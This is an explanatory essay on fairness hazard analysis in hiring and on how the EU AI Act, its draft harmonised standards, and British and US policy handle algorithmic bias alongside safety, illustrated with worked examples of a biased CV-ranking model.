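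The difference is one of degree, because the military standard also involves a value judgement when it puts a death in the same category as a loss of $10 million. Some unfairness is also easy to recognise. Hardly anyone would defend marking a candidate down because the reviewer was tired. FHA seems most useful for hazards like this, where people with different ideas of justice would still agree that something had gone wrong.

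Fairness Hazard Analysis is less useful when the employer intends the difference in treatment. In the invented process, the AI system gives higher scores to candidates from prestigious universities. The analysts rated the impact as none because the employer wanted this preference, so it needed no control. A critic might object that the preference favours people from wealthy families and rate the impact as high. Since the analysts considered the preference likely to affect decisions, that rating would raise the risk from none to high without any new fact about the process. An analysis could have failed to flag the hospital risk score in the same way if the analysts had accepted its aim of predicting cost.

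The team proposes making such judgements visible by having analysts state which interpretation of fairness they are using and record every difference they consider justified, with reasons. Analysts should also separate justified differences from unfair ones that the organisation cannot fully remove. Other people can then object if they can see the table. Some of the reasons should also be testable. For example, the manufacturer's director remarked that if a job requires an extrovert, someone who is not extroverted is not qualified. Whether the job requires an extrovert is partly a factual question, and the company could examine the performance of people who already do it.

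Another problem is that the analysts estimated likelihood by judgment instead of measuring it. Engineers who follow *MIL-STD-882E* should generally use measured frequencies when they have them, but may otherwise use verbal levels much like those in FHA. According to the standard, the probability of software failure is too hard to determine from past data, so engineers consider how much control the software has instead. FHA analysts could similarly rate how much each step influences the final decision. The team has not yet written detailed guidance for the ratings or tested their reliability, and it suggests using expert panels to develop shared criteria.

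An employer could measure some likelihoods directly. To find out whether reviewers tire, it could shuffle the applications and compare the two halves of the pile. If reviewers shortlisted 20 of the first 100 candidates and 10 of the last 100, the gap of 10 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so a small employer might need several rounds of hiring to get a clear answer. Complaints would also be of little help, because rejected candidates seldom learn how reviewers treated the others.

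### Whether hiring became fairer

Nobody has shown that FHA changes who gets hired. The team did not implement its proposed controls at either employer, so it had no outcomes to compare. Its evidence is that human resources staff found the analysis relevant and reconsidered their procedures.

The team gives several reasons for caution about even this evidence. Researchers who had helped develop FHA carried out the analyses and may have favoured findings that made it look useful. The staff had helped describe the processes and may have been inclined to approve of the results. No job candidates took part, although the hazards affect them. The team chose the two employers partly for their availability, so they do not represent employers in general. The study also had no comparison group. Staff might have found many of the same hazards by discussing fairness for the same number of hours without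 the method.

*MIL-STD-882E* requires engineers to confirm that every control they select is effective. An employer could test a scoring rubric by giving the same applications to two groups of reviewers, only one of which uses the rubric, and comparing their shortlists. If the reviewers with the rubric agreed with each other more often than those without it, the rubric would have reduced inconsistency. But a rubric that awarded points for attending a prestigious university could pass this test and still preserve a preference for those universities, so the employer would also need to compare which candidates reached each shortlist.

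## The EU AI Act and the dispute over whether bias counts as safety

Employers who try FHA do so voluntarily. From December 2027, companies that sell AI hiring systems in the European Union will be legally required to look for risks of discrimination. The same article of the EU's AI Act covers the risk that an AI system injures someone. Meanwhile, British and American officials have started to treat bias and safety as separate subjects in at least some of their work.

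### One duty for health, safety and rights

Article 1 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, sets the aim of "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights". These rights are set out in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose Article 21 forbids discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. The Act uses the safety engineers' formula for risk but applies it to harm in the wide sense, which includes violations of rights as well as injuries.

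The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. A company may therefore have to report a discriminatory system to the authorities under the same rule as one that causes a death.

The main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, already covered by EU safety law. Others have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as education, credit, policing and employment. The employment entry includes targeted job adverts, which Varshney and Alemzadeh did not count as a safety issue. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that in France, Facebook showed an advert for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and one for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although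 neither targeted a gender. The French equalities regulator found this discriminatory in October 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that its algorithms simply find the people most interested in an advert.

### A hiring system under four articles

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. It trained the model on employers' past decisions, which favoured people with unbroken careers. Illness can interrupt a career, so the model ranks many disabled applicants too low. In a test with 1,000 applicants whom experts consider qualified, the results are:

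| Qualified applicants | Number | Shortlisted | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a disability | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Without a disability | 900 | 750 | 17% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 20% |

Article 9 requires the provider (here, the company that sells the software) to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them, reduces them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It applies controls in the same order as in IEC 61508 and ISO 14971, starting with better design.

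The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, but the Act sets no figures. If the provider allows an overall miss rate of 25%, the software passes with 20%, even though it misses half the qualified disabled applicants. Under Article 9, providers must consider vulnerable groups. This is a good reason to set a separate threshold for disabled applicants, but the article does not expressly require one. The article also covers only risks that the provider can reduce through design or technical information, which would exclude most of the hazards in the two real FHA cases, such as a favoured internal candidate or a tired reviewer.

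Under Article 10, the provider must examine its data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom employers will use the system. The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. Doing so could expose the fault in the example, because a past decision to hire someone is poor evidence that the person could do the job. It could also have exposed the fault in the hospital risk score, whose developer used cost as a substitute for need.

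Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the software so that recruiters can understand its limits, override it and stay aware of possible automation bias, which the Act names. The experiments with clinicians suggest that awareness of the bias offers only weak protection, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. In the example, recruiters who read only the shortlisted CVs will catch none of the 50 misses among disabled applicants. If they also read a random tenth of the other CVs, they will see about five. Over several rounds of hiring, these checks could reveal the pattern, though they would not fix the ranking.

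Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions. It also addresses feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. Disabled people make up 10% of the qualified applicants in the example but only 6.25% of those shortlisted (50 of 800). If employers hire from the shortlist and the model learns from those hires, its training data will include even fewer successful disabled applicants than before. A provider might avoid this part of Article 15 by retraining the model in its own offices once a year. The loop would be the same, but Article 10 should still apply, because it requires an examination for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

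For most Annex III systems, including CV rankers, the provider itself checks whether it has met these requirements. Napolitano sees this as a serious gap, along with the rule that lets providers declare some listed systems not to be high-risk. A CV ranker would probably not qualify for that exemption, because it doesn't cover systems that profile people.

Article 27 also requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. A public hospital that used a high-risk system to hire nurses would have to do this assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announces a draft questionnaire for these assessments.

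### AI in products under safety law

The Act treats AI differently when the product already falls under other safety law. The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), changed part of this arrangement.

| System | How the requirements on bias reach it |
|---|---|
| Hiring software | Directly, from 2 December 2027 |
| X-ray triage software | Directly, alongside medical-device law, from 2 August 2028 |
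| Warehouse robot with an AI protective stop | Through new rules in machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Pedestrian braking in a car | Through vehicle law, which is to take up corresponding requirements "in due course" |

A pedestrian detector that misses children clearly shows that bias can be a physical danger, but Article 10 does not apply to it directly. EU legislators left such systems to vehicle rules because vehicle authorities already approve and test brakes, and a second, overlapping set of rules would add cost without necessarily preventing any collisions. This protects children only if the vehicle rules eventually include an examination for bias, which ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not guarantee.

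A similar question arises for medical devices. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that manufacturers can skip the matching part of the AI Act. The amendments forbid any reduction in the overall level of protection and list bias first among the AI-specific risks that the Act addresses to complement product law. Under ISO 14971, manufacturers can decide whether to estimate risk by group, so the Commission would find it hard to justify accepting an ordinary device risk analysis in place of Article 10.

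The amendments also narrow the term "safety component". A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers them. Software intended solely for convenience or efficiency has no safety function. This could matter for the warehouse robot's steering software, which the provider might describe as a tool for choosing fast routes. If the software brings the robot dangerously close to wheelchair users while working as designed, a lawyer could argue that it has neither failed nor malfunctioned. Safety engineers would call this a systematic failure, and regulators should read the definition the same way.

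### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the delay as a general pause. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only gave the EU more time.

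A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a system before the deadline can also generally keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. The CV software could therefore stay on the market with its bias intact. The provider might even be reluctant to correct the bias if the correction counted as a significant change, because it would then have to meet all the other requirements too.

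The Omnibus also changed the rules on sensitive data. Someone has to know which applicants have a disability to find out that the software misses half the qualified disabled applicants. EU data protection law normally forbids the use of special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI. A city could now use such data to check for bias in a tool that scores permit applications.

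Article 4a sets strict conditions. Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, must be inadequate for the task. The organisation must limit access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended allowing such use only where strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review, and the final text includes those words. Providers can rely on Article 4a before the other duties begin, so the delay does not justify postponing a bias test.

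A provider that is allowed to use the data still depends on applicants to disclose it. If all 100 disabled applicants in the example did so, the estimated miss rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If only 20 did, the margin would be about 22 points, and those 20 might differ from the others. Once a provider deletes the data, it may have to recruit new volunteers to check whether a bias has returned. Sex and age are not special categories, so testing for bias against women or older applicants is legally simpler.

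### The European standards on bias and risk

The articles give few numbers or methods, so how providers meet them depends largely on standards, which two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing at the Commission's request. If a provider follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* explains that this can apply to all of Articles 9 to 15. TR 24027, which Europe adopted in 2023, is only guidance, and following it creates no such presumption.

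The first standard to reach that stage was EN 18286 on quality management, which became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standards on bias (prEN 18283) and risk management (prEN 18228) were still drafts in December.

CEN and CENELEC opened prEN 18283 for public comment in October. According to Napolitano, the draft requires providers to identify groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in Article 21 of the Charter. Providers must then choose and justify a metric for each risk, set their tolerances before testing, and record all of this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. The Charter's list covers children and wheelchair users through age and disability, but it would not lead anyone to test a braking system on road workers in reflective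 clothing.

The draft requires the provider to show that a system is acceptable. This is stricter than checking for a statistically significant difference, because a small test can miss a large gap. The lender in TR 24027 who tested too few applicants should fail under this rule. The draft also requires providers to test the data and the system's outputs, but it only recommends testing real outcomes. The provider of the CV software could therefore comply without measuring whom recruiters hire after seeing the software's rankings.

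DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) includes in its scope bias that is unwanted by the provider and the deployer "according to their specification". An employer that prefers graduates of prestigious universities might specify this preference and consider the resulting bias wanted, as in the invented FHA case. The words "in the context of the AI Act" should limit that freedom, because specifying illegal discrimination does not make it acceptable.

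CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May. It follows much the same steps as ISO 14971. It counts damage to property as harm only when the damage can affect people's health, safety or rights, whereas IEC 61508 counts it as harm in itself. Providers must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft sets no levels. An annex discusses how to establish these criteria for interference with fundamental rights.

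The draft uses a different concept of risk from the ISO management standards. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", normally the organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, builds on this concept. CEN and CENELEC state that their draft is not for managing risks faced by organisations.

Suppose the provider of the CV software expects a 2% chance of a discrimination lawsuit that would cost €500,000. If correcting the bias costs €50,000, a manager who considers only the company's finances will not correct it, because the expected loss is only €10,000. Under prEN 18228, the provider has to assess the harm to rejected applicants even if none of them sues. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of effects on individuals and society, so a certified company could not ignore the applicants. But it could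 pass an audit of its management system without showing that this product is acceptably safe or fair.

Critics question whether standards bodies should make these choices. *Standardised bias?* raises doubts about feasibility, legitimacy and the protection of fundamental rights. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a November request for the Commission to be more open. The faster development of standards adds to the concern. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets an AI standard skip its final vote after a positive consultation. Comments from that consultation can then be addressed only in the next version.

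### Governments that separate bias from safety

When Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government said it would examine risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Its priorities would be serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

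This changed the remit of one institute but not British discrimination law, and the Equality Act 2010 still applies to employers who use AI. The data protection regulator had already audited AI recruitment tools in 2024 and found that some let recruiters filter out candidates with protected characteristics. This division of labour can work if another body has the authority and technical skill to test for bias.

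In the United States, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) called for a revision of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The plan did not mention harmful bias by name. The 2023 framework lists "safe" and "fair – with harmful bias managed" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI, so NIST had already distinguished the two subjects while keeping both in one process. The plan's instruction applies most directly to a passage on the diversity of the teams that manage AI risks, which matters because the results of a hazard analysis depend on who carries it out.

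Some American policy treats bias and safety together. In an April 2025 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, which it defined by significant effects on "rights or safety". The previous administration had used separate categories for systems that affect rights and systems that affect safety.

US officials also use "bias" to mean political slant. A July 2025 executive order requires language models bought by federal agencies to be ideologically neutral. A chatbot with a political slant and a detector that misses children need different tests, and a policy on one problem may do nothing about the other.

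### The case for and against a single approach

The practical argument for treating bias as part of safety is that bias and other safety problems have overlapping causes and methods. Too few training examples of a group can make a detector miss children or a CV-screening model miss suitable disabled applicants, and engineers can find either fault by comparing miss rates between groups. Separating bias from safety is risky when bias causes an injury. If a hospital's safety team leaves bias to a fairness team, the safety team may check only an X-ray classifier's overall miss rate, while the fairness team may lack the authority to stop the hospital from using the classifier.

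The main argument for separating bias from safety is that it lets an institute focus. A specialist in biological weapons is unlikely to know much about employment discrimination, and an institute with limited staff has to choose. This is a reasonable defence of the British decision but a weak objection to the AI Act, because the provider of a CV ranker does no weapons research that work on bias could displace. Providers face a different risk, since a small company that must consider health, safety and every right in the Charter may produce a long but shallow analysis.

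Disagreement about values is a harder problem. In Napolitano's example, 100 applicants wear blue shoes and 100 wear red, and 50 of the blue group and 20 of the red group are qualified. Recommending an equal share of each group might mean choosing 30 people from each. Finding 80% of the qualified people in each group would mean choosing 40 from the blue group and 16 from the red. Napolitano argues that no single answer is right, and under the draft standard the provider chooses.

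A US executive order of December 2025 objected that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination may "force AI models to produce false results". This can happen if a hiring tool must recommend the same share of applicants from each group. If only 20 red-shoe applicants are qualified and the tool recommends 30, at least ten of its recommendations are wrong. The objection does not apply to a provider who improves the model until it finds 80% of the qualified people in each group. It is even weaker when bias causes physical injuries, because hardly anyone thinks a car should brake less reliably for children. Disputes over fair hiring are therefore a poor reason to remove bias from the safety analysis of cars and medical devices.

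The last difficulty is deciding how much discrimination to tolerate. Safety engineers accept that some risk always remains, but EU law generally forbids direct discrimination however rare it is, and allows indirect discrimination only if the measure causing it is necessary for a legitimate aim. If a provider tolerates a gap of five percentage points in rejection rates and its software assesses 10,000 qualified disabled applicants a year, it has accepted up to 500 extra rejections, and writing that number in a risk file can look like permission to discriminate.

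The Commission's method for EU-funded AI researchers avoids numbers. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that researchers rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without averaging across rights. This prevents a minor effect on privacy from hiding a serious effect on equality. But a rating for everyone affected could still hide a serious effect on one group, just as an overall miss rate can hide a high miss rate for one group.

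No finite test can prove that a gap is exactly zero, so refusing to set any tolerance would not solve the problem. It would be better to treat the tolerance as a condition for releasing the software, while every rejected applicant keeps the right to challenge the decision. Applicants would also need to know what the provider had tolerated, but Napolitano notes that under the current draft standard only providers and authorities see the bias profile.
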